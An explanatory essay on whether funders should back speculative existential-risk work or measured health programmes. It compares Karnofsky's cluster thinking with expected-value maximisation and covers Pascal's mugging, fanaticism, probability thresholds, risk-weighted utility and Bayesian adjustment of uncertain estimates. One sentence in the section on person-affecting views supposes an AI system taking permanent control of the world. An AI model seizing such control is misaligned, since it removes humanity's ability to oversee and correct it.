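# Funding speculative existential-risk work: weighing many considerations or maximising expected value

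## The funder's choice and two ways to make it

Philanthropists who want to do as much good as possible can fund a health programme whose results researchers have measured, or work that might slightly lower the chance of human extinction. One way to compare such options is to build a single model, put a best guess on every quantity in it, and fund the option with the highest estimated value. Another is to assess each project from several separate angles, limit the influence of the least reliable ones, and fund the project that looks best overall. When one of the options is a project to prevent extinction, the two methods often favour different choices, mostly because of the size of one number.

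For the health programme, the funder could choose New Incentives, which pays caregivers in northern Nigeria to bring babies to clinics for routine vaccines. It is on *Our Top Charities*, a list that the American charity evaluator GiveWell last updated in September 2025. GiveWell estimates that the programme costs about $146 per vaccinated infant and $4,500 per life saved, so a million dollars would save roughly 220 lives. It rates the evidence as exceptionally strong, partly because a high-quality study of the programme found a large effect.

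The other option is to fund speculative work on reducing existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that could end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or do drastic and lasting damage to its potential. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are examples, but Bostrom suspects that most of the danger lies in future technologies, for which no rigorous statistical method can supply a precise probability. So a funder has no trial results or known cost per life saved to go on.

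### How future lives come to dominate the sum

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A bet that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of $50. For a project against extinction, it helps to split the sum into what the project does for the present generations and what it does for everyone who would live after them. The second part is the far-future term:

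expected value ≈ benefit to present generations + (cut in the probability of extinction × number of future lives)

Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and that a billion people can live on it at any one time. With lives of normal length, that makes at least 10^16 future people. He calls this his most conservative estimate, since it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. If a project cuts the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, the far-future term is 10^-8 × 10^16 = 10^8, or a hundred million lives.

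To match the vaccines' 220 lives on the far-future term alone, a million-dollar project would have to reduce the probability of extinction by only about 2 in 100 trillion. Nobody can measure or rule out a change that small. Moderate pessimism about the future doesn't help much. If a funder gives humanity one chance in a thousand of lasting the full billion years, the population figure falls to 10^13, and the project would need to reduce the risk by about 2 in 100 billion, still far too small to observe.

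The sum rests on the moral premise that a life counts the same whenever someone lives it. Bostrom adopts this premise as a simplification. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley defend it in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, as part of their argument that present actions often matter most for their effects on the long-run future. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill compare near-future and far-future benefits numerically. They take the good done by antimalarial bed nets as an approximate upper limit on what a given amount of money can achieve in the near future, then look for options whose far-future benefits exceed it.

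### Two charities, two answers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, named the two procedures in a June 2014 GiveWell blog post, *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*. "Sequence thinking" is his term for single-model reasoning, in which the funder breaks the decision into questions, makes a best guess on each, and accepts whatever the guesses jointly imply. "Cluster thinking" is his term for weighing perspectives, in which the funder asks what each of several models or rules of thumb would recommend, then weighs the recommendations, taking account of how uncertain each one is.

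In his example, one charity vaccinates children against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea, and another does basic research meant to improve the odds that humanity eventually colonises space. Colonising space is a different goal from preventing extinction, but both calculations multiply a small change in probability by an enormous payoff.

The single-model reasoner starts with an estimate of lives saved per dollar for the vaccine charity, cuts it by 50% because the charity may have understated its costs or overstated its evidence, then cuts what remains by 50% for doubts about the organisation's competence. This leaves a quarter of the original estimate. The reasoner also makes successive cuts to the space charity's estimate: 95% because the calculation is so speculative, 75% for doubts about competence, 80% because expert opinion seems to favour the vaccine charity, and 95% because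 charities of the vaccine kind have a better track record. Together, these cuts leave one part in 8,000 of the original estimate (0.05 × 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.05).

In Karnofsky's example, the space charity still wins after the discounts. He uses letters in place of the raw estimates, but the discounts reduce the space charity's estimate 2,000 times more than the vaccine charity's, so the space charity comes out ahead whenever its raw estimate was more than 2,000 times higher. An estimate with an input like 10^16 can easily have a lead that large. The reasoner could always add another discount, but each one is a guess by the same person who guessed the original figures, and there is no obvious point at which to stop.

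A funder who weighs perspectives has the same facts. The expected-value calculation for the vaccines looks good and probably isn't badly wrong, so it counts heavily in their favour. The calculation for space research looks better still, even after the discounts, but it counts only lightly in its favour because the estimate is so uncertain. The funder also feels fairly sure about the vaccine charity's apparent competence, the experts' preference and the track record of similar charities. Most of the well-supported considerations favour the vaccines, so the funder gives the money to the vaccine charity.

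This example doesn't treat the two causes alike. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented under the GiveWell post, pointed out that differences of many orders of magnitude often appear because somebody has counted the effects on future generations for one cause but not for the other. Here the vaccine charity gets credit only for the children it saves, though healthier children presumably affect later generations too. Bostrom makes the related point that saving a billion lives would almost certainly change existential risk, for better or worse, by an amount that matters more than the billion lives. Karnofsky agreed that treating both causes alike would bring the estimates closer together. He doubted that it would settle much, because the indirect effects of a bed net are themselves a guess, and reasonable guesses vary enough to outweigh everything else in the estimate. I think Shulman and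 Karnofsky are both right, so the single-model answer depends heavily on which indirect effects the modeller includes.

### Sandboxing and robustness

The two procedures differ in whether they cap the influence of uncertain arguments. Karnofsky says that weighing perspectives "sandboxes" such arguments, meaning that they can move the decision only so far, however large an effect they imply. A shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than an equally shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising. He often pairs the cap with what he calls regression to normality, under which an argument needs better support the stranger the action it recommends.

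Karnofsky concedes that weighing perspectives can look odd, since a funder might end up giving equal weight to "this charity seems better run" and "that charity's goal is 200 billion times as important". Robert Wiblin, another commenter, objected with an example. Suppose people believe the solar system is all there is, and a space charity scores five out of five for potential impact but loses overall. Astronomers then discover a hundred billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, making the universe 10^22 times larger than anyone thought. The charity still scores five out of five and still loses. Wiblin conjectured that weighing perspectives makes a funder right more often but lowers the average amount of good done, because the mistakes will cluster in the cases with the most at stake. Karnofsky rejected the conjecture and said that even an ideal reasoner might leave the decision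 unchanged after such a discovery. The disagreement matters a great deal for extinction, where a single correct bet could be worth more than all the others together.

Nick Beckstead, who had worked at GiveWell, gave a more practical example. The reasons against some action are that it would be weird, rude or against company policy, plus a half-formed worry that it could cause a nuclear meltdown. He thought the worry about a meltdown should surely be able to decide the matter. Karnofsky replied by making his rule more precise. An argument's certainty limits how much weight it can have, and its importance still counts within that limit. Extremely uncertain arguments can matter a little, moderately certain ones can matter a lot if the stakes are high, and highly certain ones can matter overwhelmingly.

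Karnofsky calls the relevant kind of certainty robustness, and admits that he hasn't defined it very precisely. Roughly, it is the chance that a conclusion would stay the same if its holder had more information and perspectives, or improved the model. Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, a technical supplement to the post, compares two bets. One pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. The other pays $100 if a business goes public, which an investor who knows very little about the business estimates has a 50% chance of happening. Both bets have an expected value of $50. But an investor who knows that only a third of their past bets were winners should still take the coin flip, and might sensibly refuse the business, because an estimate based on so much guesswork could easily be too high. The supplement expresses this as a formula for Bayesian adjustment, in which more uncertain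 models move the final estimate less.

Model uncertainty is the possibility that a model itself is wrong, as distinct from chance within the model. Health charities have this problem too. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, from December 2023, gives an example. To estimate what share of diarrhoea deaths the rotavirus vaccine could prevent, GiveWell's researchers had divided rotavirus deaths by all diarrhoea deaths among children under five. They got 36% in Bauchi, Nigeria, and 2% in Bihar, India, which would make the vaccine almost useless in Bihar. But a randomised trial in India had found that the vaccine reduced severe gastroenteritis by 54%, so the researchers concluded that the 2% was a bad input. They could do so because they had a trial to check it against, and nobody has an equivalent trial for a project to prevent extinction.

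### What the two procedures have in common

Both reasoners in Karnofsky's example calculate expected value, and both consider expert opinion and track records. They differ over whether every consideration must go into one formula. Karnofsky explicitly denies that the dispute is between people who calculate and people who trust their instincts, and his own organisation has continued to calculate. GiveWell (2017), in a description of its methods updated in April 2025, calls cost-effectiveness the single most important input into its evaluation of a programme's impact, while also giving weight to track record and the strength of the evidence.

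The word "aggregation" can also cause confusion because it has two meanings. Moral philosophers usually use it to mean adding up welfare across people, as Bostrom does when he assumes that two similar lives have twice the value of one. It can also mean combining several considerations into one decision, which is a separate issue. A funder can believe that ten lives are worth ten times as much as one and still refuse to allocate money based on a single uncertain model.

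Karnofsky regards both procedures as workable approximations to an ideal way of combining beliefs, and neither as correct in theory. He says that they converge when someone can do the expected-value calculation robustly enough, as engineers sometimes can. He doesn't think the cap rules out extinction risk as a cause. In the supplement, he says that he has long considered reducing global catastrophic risk promising, and that he doesn't want people to assume a probability is tiny because it is hard to estimate. He objects instead to a particular chain of reasoning, in which a donor feels too unsure to give a wild claim odds below one in a million, multiplies one in a million by 10^50 lives, and comes away certain that the donation is overwhelmingly valuable.

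Karnofsky therefore uses the two procedures for different purposes. He uses single-model reasoning to generate ideas, reflect on them and argue about them, since it makes assumptions explicit and lets people reach a surprising conclusion before conventional wisdom leads them to dismiss it. He weighs perspectives when making the final choice between options. He thinks the world needs more single-model reasoning than it has. He once dismissed the views of people focused on the long-term future about which global catastrophic risks are most worrying, considering them naive chains of logic, but changed his mind when he learned how much research lay behind them. A single-model argument can therefore carry more weight in the final choice if people do the work to make it robust. Karnofsky also supports betting on novel ideas that are probably flawed, as long as this helps people test and refine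 them and doesn't get in the way of more promising bets.

### What would count as evidence

Even in global health, funders mostly can't compare the two procedures by running both for a few decades and counting the lives saved. GiveWell reduces the measured effect of childhood deworming on adult income by 87% because its researchers doubt the original result, but it admits that it can't tell whether the reduction brings the figure closer to the truth, since nobody observes the true effect. The problem is worse for extinction risk, because if humanity survives the century, the survivors will have no direct way of knowing whether any particular grant helped.

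That leaves indirect evidence. Some of it comes from arguments from principle, which test whether a rule gives an acceptable answer in a described case. Wiblin's expanding universe is one such argument against the cap. On the other side, Karnofsky imagines a drunk person who reasons that jumping from a height has high expected value. A fixed limit on strange conclusions would serve the drunk better than trying to discount them properly, because the discounts would come from the same impaired judgement. Other evidence comes from calculation. If careful estimates shrink the far-future term to an ordinary size, funders have much less to disagree about, but if it stays huge under almost any assumptions, the choice of procedure decides where the money goes.

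Karnofsky cites the forecaster Nate Silver and the psychologist Philip Tetlock to argue that successful forecasters combine many models and avoid giving any one too much weight. This evidence supports weighing many perspectives, but it comes from fields such as politics and finance, where forecasters soon find out whether they were right. The evidence is also about accuracy, while Wiblin was worried about the rare decision where a great deal depends on a conclusion that most of the models miss.

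The record of funders' decisions offers the closest available view of the two procedures in use, but it is messy. Karnofsky named the Copenhagen Consensus, which ranks causes by benefit-cost ratio, as about as close to single-model reasoning as one generally sees, but even there a panel of economists changes some of the conclusions at the end.

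## Arguments from principle: should the far future decide?

Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis has perhaps the plainest statement of the case for putting the far future first. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Humanity might last for millions, billions or even trillions of years.
2. If it might, the future has an astronomically large expected value.
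3. People alive today can do things that would, in expectation, alter the long-run course of that future by more than a ridiculously small amount.
4. If all this is right, then setting the future on the best long-run course matters more than anything else, judged from a global perspective.

How long humanity might last and whether anyone can affect its course are empirical questions, but concluding that a long future would be enormously valuable takes moral premises. Beckstead names three. Period Independence means that each period of history adds its own value to the total, so a good thirtieth century is worth the same whatever happened in the twelfth. Additionality means that extra people with good lives make a period better. Temporal Impartiality means that the date of a period doesn't affect its value. His fourth assumption, Risk Neutrality, amounts to ranking uncertain options by their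 expected value. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, a summary of the same research, he accepts that if premises of this kind are relaxed much, the far future matters far less and causes such as health in poor countries become more pressing.

### The numbers and the moral premises

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many people could live if humanity spread beyond the Earth. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, to contain about 10^13 stars, and supposes that ten billion people could live around each. That makes 10^23 people at any one time, and each second of delay in settling those stars would mean the loss of more than 10^13 potential lives. If minds can run on computers, he puts the loss at about 10^29 lives per second.

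Bostrom argues that for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", ahead of developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while what people do now might change the date of space settlement by only years or decades. Reducing the risk of never settling space by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 1% of a billion years is 10 million.

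Bostrom's 2013 paper uses an even larger figure of 10^52 lives of ordinary length, most of them lived on computers. He gives this figure a 1% chance of being right and imagines a project that cuts existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point. He values the project at 10^20 lives, but his inputs multiply to 10^30, so the published value is too low by a factor of ten billion. Correcting the error doesn't change his conclusion, which is a little worrying because his argument rests on multiplication.

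Greaves and MacAskill try to avoid depending on the most extravagant scenarios. They point out that the largest scenario anyone takes seriously tends to dominate the expected number of future people. For example, a 0.01% credence that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds at least 10^32. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* therefore uses three smaller estimates of future lives: a main estimate of 10^24, a low estimate of 10^18, and a restricted estimate of 10^14, which corresponds to ten billion people per century on Earth for a million years. On the restricted estimate, spending on asteroids or pandemics does less expected good than spending on bed nets. Only work on artificial superintelligence still does more, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports their figures for it. For a reader who gives no credence to space settlement or digital minds, the argument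 therefore depends on a judgement about the risk from artificial superintelligence.

Greaves and MacAskill say that discounting future welfare simply because it is in the future would defeat the argument, even at a modest rate. At 1% a year, an endless future with a constant population counts for only about as much as 100 undiscounted years. But almost all moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting, as do a fair number of economists.

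More people dispute the premise that extra lives make the world better. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist don't lose anything. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that, on this view, sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of some six billion lives. That is a very large disaster, but roughly on the scale of world poverty and disease, so preventing it wouldn't automatically take priority. He adds that if people already alive have even a 1% chance of surviving to enjoy a settled universe, they might have an astronomical amount to gain, although they would then have reason to want it settled quickly as well as safely. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a huge population might exist whether or not an AI system, or a dictator armed with one, took permanent control, and the question would then be how well those people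 lived.

Someone can accept that a project does the most good and still deny that anyone ought to fund it. Greaves and MacAskill answer that when the stakes are very high, people ought to choose something close to the best option, provided that doing so neither wrongs anyone nor requires a great personal sacrifice. A critic can object that tiny benefits to very many people don't add up to an obligation. Greaves and MacAskill respond with the case of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, who may well have been obliged to serve even though serving would make almost no difference to any particular person. They concede that a funder who turns down a health programme gives up the chance to save many identified people, which nobody in the wartime example has to do.

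### Why a single choice should follow expected value

The usual defence of maximising expected value is that it works well in the long run. A funder who makes a thousand independent grants, each with a 10% chance of saving 50 lives, will probably save about 5,000 people. The same number of grants with a much lower expected value would almost certainly save fewer.

This defence is of little use for extinction. Suppose each million-dollar grant has a one-in-100-million chance of preventing it. After a thousand such grants, the chance that any of them worked is 1 in 100,000, and the funder would have to spend about $100 trillion before a success became likely. The grants also aren't independent, because an error in the model of the risk would affect all of them. And if humanity does go extinct, there are no later grants over which the results could average out.

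Decision theorists have therefore looked for reasons that apply to a choice made only once. The best known is the independence axiom. Suppose a funder prefers grant A to grant B, but a coin toss will determine whether the chosen grant goes ahead. On heads it does, and on tails the money goes to a third project. Independence requires the funder to still choose A, since tails leads to the same result either way. If the funder's preferences also form a complete and consistent ranking, and satisfy a technical condition called continuity, the funder must rank gambles as if assigning each outcome a number, called its utility, and maximising expected utility.

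But the axioms don't determine the shape of the utility scale. A funder could satisfy all of them while thinking that lives beyond the first billion add little value. The astronomical argument also requires utility to rise in proportion to the number of lives. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, mention proofs that get much closer to this claim by starting from two principles that utilitarians usually accept. Under the Pareto principle, if two options give every person equally good prospects, neither option is better. Under anonymity, it doesn't matter which person receives a given benefit.

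Suppose a thousand people will die without help. One option saves a single person, drawn by lot. The other has a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving all of them and otherwise saves nobody. Each person has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of living either way, so by the Pareto principle the options are equally good. By anonymity, saving a person drawn by lot is as good as saving a particular person chosen beforehand. So a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a thousand people is as good as saving one person for sure. The same reasoning works for a million people or for 10^16, with proportionally smaller chances, and it doesn't depend on repeating the gamble.

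This is a better argument than the one from the long run, but it has a gap when applied to extinction. Most of the people in the far-future term will exist only if humanity survives, and it is unclear whether someone who might never exist has prospects to compare. Some people will also reject the Pareto step. They would rather be certain of saving one person than accept a 99.9% chance that everyone dies, even though none of the thousand has a reason to share that preference.

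### The mugger and the devil

If value has no upper limit and expected value settles every choice, anyone can exploit the chooser by promising enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, raised this problem under the name "Pascal's mugging", and Bostrom turned it into a dialogue in 2009. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues the story. A stranger claims magical powers and asks for Pascal's wallet, which is worth as much to Pascal as one day of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the stranger is honest at 10^-16, and the stranger offers him 10^18 happy days. The expected gain is 100 days against a loss of one, so Pascal hands over the wallet. A lower probability wouldn't have helped him, because the stranger names the reward only after hearing the probability.

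Karnofsky replies that one should adjust such a shaky estimate towards what one expected beforehand. Russell finds that allowing for one's own errors in judging tiny probabilities can lead a sensible person to refuse many of these offers. In the models he considers, however, the correction is always finite, so the person would still accept some larger offer.

Unlike the mugger, someone seeking a grant to prevent extinction can't make the future larger to offset the funder's doubts. The probabilities may also be less extreme. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a billion dollars of carefully chosen spending on AI safety has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe. People wear cycle helmets against a risk of one in a million, which is about the risk of cycling 35 miles. But a $10,000 share of that spending buys only a one-in-ten-billion chance, and Greaves and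 MacAskill are less sure what to say about donations of that size.

Beckstead and Thomas use a story to show that the problem isn't limited to expected value. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years, with a 99.9% chance of working, and then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night. Every trade seemed good, yet the last ticket seems far worse than the first.

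There are only three ways to respond. Someone can be timid, which means that at some point they turn down a slightly less likely prize however much larger it is. If they are never timid, enough small steps will take them from a certain prize to a gamble with as tiny a probability of winning as they like, with each option better than the one before. They must then either prefer the final gamble to the certain prize, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, or deny that "better than" is transitive. Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism, the view that for any sure good, some tiny probability of a large enough good is better.

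Beckstead and Thomas say little about denying that if each ticket is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first. The standard objection to denying this is that it leaves people open to another kind of exploitation. If someone prefers each new ticket to the previous one but prefers the first to the last, the devil can charge them a fee for every trade, including the one that returns them to the first ticket.

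Fanaticism has other troubling implications. If even a tiny chance of a finite prize can beat a certainty when the prize is large enough, then any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any guaranteed finite good. A fanatical funder would therefore have to consider which grants slightly raise the chance of eternal bliss before looking at vaccines or asteroids. Beckstead and Thomas also show that fanaticism conflicts with some very plausible dominance principles, which concern options that seem better however things turn out. The classic example is the St Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles with every toss of a coin until it lands tails. Every possible prize is finite, but the game's expected value is infinite, so whatever the player wins, they ought to give it up to play again.

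A funder who doubts fanaticism may still have to act on it. Many philosophers think that people who are unsure which theory of value is right should weight the theories by their probabilities and maximise the expected result. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, on this approach, anyone who gives fanaticism any credence at all must choose fanatically, even if they are 95% sure that it is wrong.

### Capping the value of the future

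The most natural way to be timid is to hold that extra lives make the world better by less and less, and that their total value never passes some limit. The person with the ticket can then stop trading once the prize is close to that limit.

If the value of future lives has a ceiling, the funder's calculation uses that ceiling in place of the size of the future. Suppose a million-dollar project cuts the probability of extinction by 10^-8, and the value of future lives is capped at K present lives. The far-future term is then at most 10^-8 × K, whether the future holds 10^16 people or 10^52. To exceed the 220 lives that the same money would save through vaccines, K has to be more than 22 billion, which is less than three times the present world population. So a ceiling high enough to seem humane may still favour the extinction project. The ceiling does stop the result from depending on the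 most extreme population figures, because a project that cuts the risk by only 10^-20 would do less good than the vaccines under any ceiling below 2.2 × 10^22 present lives.

Beckstead and Thomas think the consequences of timidity are unacceptable, and one of their arguments uses a raffle in which a golden ticket has a 10% chance of coming up. If it does, a mechanism saves 1,000 people. An improved mechanism would save 10,000 instead, but with a 1% chance of failing and saving only 999. That seems plainly better. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails, and so on. After a thousand improvements, the mechanism has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people and otherwise saves nobody. A funder who is timid about such cases must say that this final version is no better than the original, so at some step they must reject an improvement that, if the ticket comes up, would almost certainly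 save ten times as many people and at worst save one fewer.

Their other general argument involves distant galaxies. Suppose that with some probability p, a certain number of people will exist in a galaxy that nobody here can affect. One project has a minute chance of adding the same number of people on Earth if the distant population doesn't exist. Another would add a trillion times as many people, with a trillion times the probability, but only if the distant population does exist. The second project seems obviously better. Across the whole universe, though, the first slightly raises the chance that anyone exists at all, while the second makes a possible large population much larger. A timid person holds that a slight loss of probability can outweigh any gain in numbers, so they must sometimes deny that the second project is better. On this view, what the funder should do on Earth depends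 on people the funder can't affect. Hayden Wilkinson, who accepts fanaticism in his 2022 article *In Defense of Fanaticism*, similarly objects that someone who rejects it may have to study ancient Egypt before deciding whom to help today.

A defender of the ceiling could say that people's judgements about other galaxies and prizes of 10^1003 lives are unreliable. That is a fair objection to the examples, but it applies equally to the feeling that the last ticket is worse than the first. The ceiling looks weakest where lives are bad. To avoid letting tiny chances of vast suffering override everything else, a funder would also have to set a floor, beyond which more suffering hardly makes things worse. Beckstead and Thomas see no sign that additional years of misery become less bad as the total grows.

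### Ignoring very small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of the idea. With a threshold of one in a million, Pascal would treat the chance that the mugger keeps his promise as zero, and so would not hand over his wallet.

Beckstead and Thomas first object to the usual wording of the rule. Suppose the devil offers ten happy years with a probability of one half. Those years could unfold in billions of slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. If each way counts as a separate outcome, the rule treats a very good offer as worthless. They suggest a fix called tail discounting. The chooser ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best, sets aside those at each end whose combined probability is below the threshold,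 and compares the expected value of the rest. The outcomes set aside are used only to break ties.

Applied to extinction, the repaired rule surprisingly keeps tiny reductions in risk and removes unlikely scenarios about how large the future could be. Suppose the chance of extinction this century is 10%, at the low end of the range that Bostrom described in 2013 as fairly typical of people who had studied the question. Extinction and survival are then both far too likely to be set aside, so if a grant raises the chance of survival from 90% to 90.000001%, the whole improvement counts. But Greaves and MacAskill base their low estimate of 10^18 lives on a one-in-a-billion credence that people settle the solar system, and a threshold of one in a million would eliminate that scenario.

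A funder who wants to leave out extinction projects must therefore apply the threshold to the probability that the grant itself makes the difference. For this project that probability is 10^-8, which is below one in a million, so the far-future term drops to zero and the funder chooses the vaccines. But if 100,000 funders were each offered a project of this size and the effects added up, the grants together would lower the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, a thousand times the threshold. Each funder would still ignore the effect of their own grant, so none of the projects would be funded. A single foundation with the same total budget could follow the same rule and fund the whole programme.

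The same problem arises on a smaller scale with safety measures. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that wearing a seat belt on a one-mile drive lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion. That reduction may seem negligible for one trip, but over 10,000 trips it adds up to about one in 100,000. The obvious answer is to apply the threshold to whole policies, such as always wearing a seat belt. But a funder then has to decide which policy a grant belongs to. The policy could be the foundation's spending this year, its spending over its lifetime, or everything anyone will ever spend on preventing extinction, and the rule can give opposite answers depending on the choice.

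### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

Many people would take a certain $400,000 over an even chance of a million. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, allows for this kind of caution without putting a ceiling on utility. If an option leads to a worse outcome, or with probability p to a better one, its value is

utility of the worse outcome + r(p) × (utility of the better outcome − utility of the worse outcome)

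The function r expresses the chooser's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which gives a 50% chance of something better a weight of only 25%.

Suppose the funder counts each life saved as one unit of utility and compares the vaccines' 220 lives with a 1% chance of saving 100,000 people. The gamble has an expected value of 1,000 lives, but with the squared weights it is worth only 0.0001 × 100,000 = 10, so the funder chooses the vaccines. If the gamble could save 10 million people, it would be worth 1,000, and the funder would take it. Beckstead and Thomas make the general point that r(p) is small when p is small but still above zero. A cautious funder therefore needs a larger prize before choosing a long shot, but can still behave fanatically, because a large enough prize always outweighs the safer option.

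Whether the theory favours projects to prevent extinction depends again on what the funder is cautious about. If the funder applies the weighting to the difference the grant makes, squaring reduces a probability of 10^-8 to 10^-16. With 10^16 future people, the far-future term is then worth one life, far less than the vaccines. With Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10^24, it is worth a hundred million lives. But if the funder applies the weighting to the state of the world, extinction is the bad outcome that a cautious person most wants to avoid. Raising the chance of survival from 90% to 90.000001% raises its square by 1.8 × 10^-8, so the grant is worth 1.8 times as much as it is to someone neutral about risk.

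Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares causes for donors, draws the same distinction. It finds that caution about outcomes makes reducing existential risk more attractive, while caution about making a difference makes people reluctant to fund work that will probably achieve nothing. Caution about outcomes is easier for a philanthropist to defend. The people who might die in a catastrophe benefit equally whichever funder prevents it, and a funder who accepts saving fewer lives in expectation to be surer of having made a difference is partly protecting their own record.

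Caution about outcomes can also favour extinction over survival, as the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued, because the future might be terrible. For example, survival might bring a 70% chance of a very good future, valued at 1, and a 30% chance of an equally bad one, valued at −1, with extinction valued at 0. The expected value of survival is then 0.4, but with squared weights its value is −1 + 0.49 × 2 = −0.02, so the cautious chooser would very slightly prefer certain extinction to certain survival. On these numbers, a small cut in a 10% risk of extinction would still count as an improvement. If the bad future were a little more than twice as bad as the good one is good, the cut would count as harmful, although its expected value would still be positive.

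Few people will want to act on that result, and it depends on assumed odds that nobody can check. But it does mean that a funder can't cite caution in general as a reason for or against preventing extinction. The funder has to estimate how likely a terrible future is. The usual calculations leave this out because they treat every future life as a benefit. The possibility of a bad future also matters to funders who are neutral about risk. Beckstead's thesis recommends trying to improve humanity's long-run course in general, a wider aim than ensuring its survival. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an article from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run future, also examines whether people who put the far future first should work only on existential risk.

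### Acting on principles that conflict

Beckstead leaves the paradox unsolved in his thesis. He knows of no consistent set of principles that does better than the inconsistent ones people already hold, so he recommends continuing to use those "tastefully". Greaves and MacAskill are more inclined to stay with expected value. They think fanaticism is one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail, but suspect that intuitions about very small probabilities are less reliable than the theory.

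The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel sees less need for a consistent theory. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a response to Beckstead and Thomas, he treats decision theory as a tool that fails when the values are huge and that people can set aside when it gives bad results, as they made decisions without it for most of history. His position suits a funder who weighs different perspectives, because such a funder already limits how far a shaky calculation can move a decision.

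It is hard to say at what point expected-value reasoning stops being reliable. The mugger's offer and Bostrom's billionth of a billionth of a percentage point are easy cases, but Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI safety is much harder to dismiss as a quirk of enormous numbers. If a billion dollars cuts the risk of a catastrophe as bad as extinction by one in 100,000, then with eight billion people alive it saves about 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. That is less than three times GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a life through New Incentives' vaccine programme, before counting anyone in the far future. A funder who rejects fanaticism entirely could still choose the AI project while giving future generations only a small fraction of the weight Bostrom gives them, provided the one-in-100,000 figure is roughly right.

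## Adjusting an uncertain estimate towards prior expectations

Greaves and MacAskill's figure of one in 100,000 is a guess, like nearly every probability in a calculation about extinction. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky argued that a funder should not act on a rough estimate without first combining it with what they already had reason to expect, known as the prior. This applies even if the estimate seems as likely to be too low as too high. He still supported expected value as a goal, and told readers of GiveWell's copy of the post on the forum LessWrong that he tries to maximise the expected good he does and is neutral about risk when giving.

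He starts with restaurants. A new one has three online reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant's rating more, though its average is lower. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, dealt with this by treating every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. With v real reviews averaging R, the rating was

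adjusted rating = (v × R + 10 × 3.66) ÷ (v + 10)

A beer with three five-star reviews gets 3.97, and one with a hundred gets 4.88. The same formula gives the new restaurant 3.97 and the old one 4.70.

The number ten is a judgement call, and Karnofsky found no formal justification for it. He recalled that when the site switched from a larger number to a smaller one, little-known beers overtook mainstream ones at the top of the list.

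### Why a larger claim can count for less

Charities don't come with a count of reviews, so Karnofsky measures reliability by the spread of the possible errors. Suppose the funder's prior for the value of a grant is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation s. An estimate e has normally distributed errors with standard deviation t. The squares of s and t are the variances, and the adjusted mean is an average of m and e in which each is weighted by the inverse of its variance:

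adjusted value = (m/s² + e/t²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/t²)

Dario Amodei, a physicist who now heads the AI company Anthropic, worked this out at GiveWell's request. BeerAdvocate's rule has the same form, because the error variance of an average rating is inversely proportional to the number of reviews.

On a scale where zero is the value of an average grant and one unit is a standard deviation of the prior, an estimate of 10 falls to 8 if its error has a standard deviation of 0.5, to 5 if that standard deviation is 1, and to 0.1 if it is 10.

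Now suppose a mugger, or an enthusiastic fundraiser, claims that an action is worth X, on so little evidence that the true figure could easily be zero or 2X. Karnofsky represents this by giving the error a standard deviation of X. The prior then has a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/X², so the adjusted value is

(0 + X/X²) ÷ (1 + 1/X²) = X ÷ (X² + 1)

After the adjustment, a claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. Once the claim passes 1, raising it makes the action less attractive, so the mugger can no longer persuade by promising more.

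A fixed discount doesn't have this effect. Someone who assumes the mugger's claim is 99.99% likely to be worthless still values a claim of a million at 100, whereas Karnofsky's formula gives it a value of about a millionth. This is his answer to someone who reasons from a single model and keeps multiplying a huge estimate by 10% or 20% to be conservative. The size of the discount has to depend on how rough the estimate is and how far it is from the prior.

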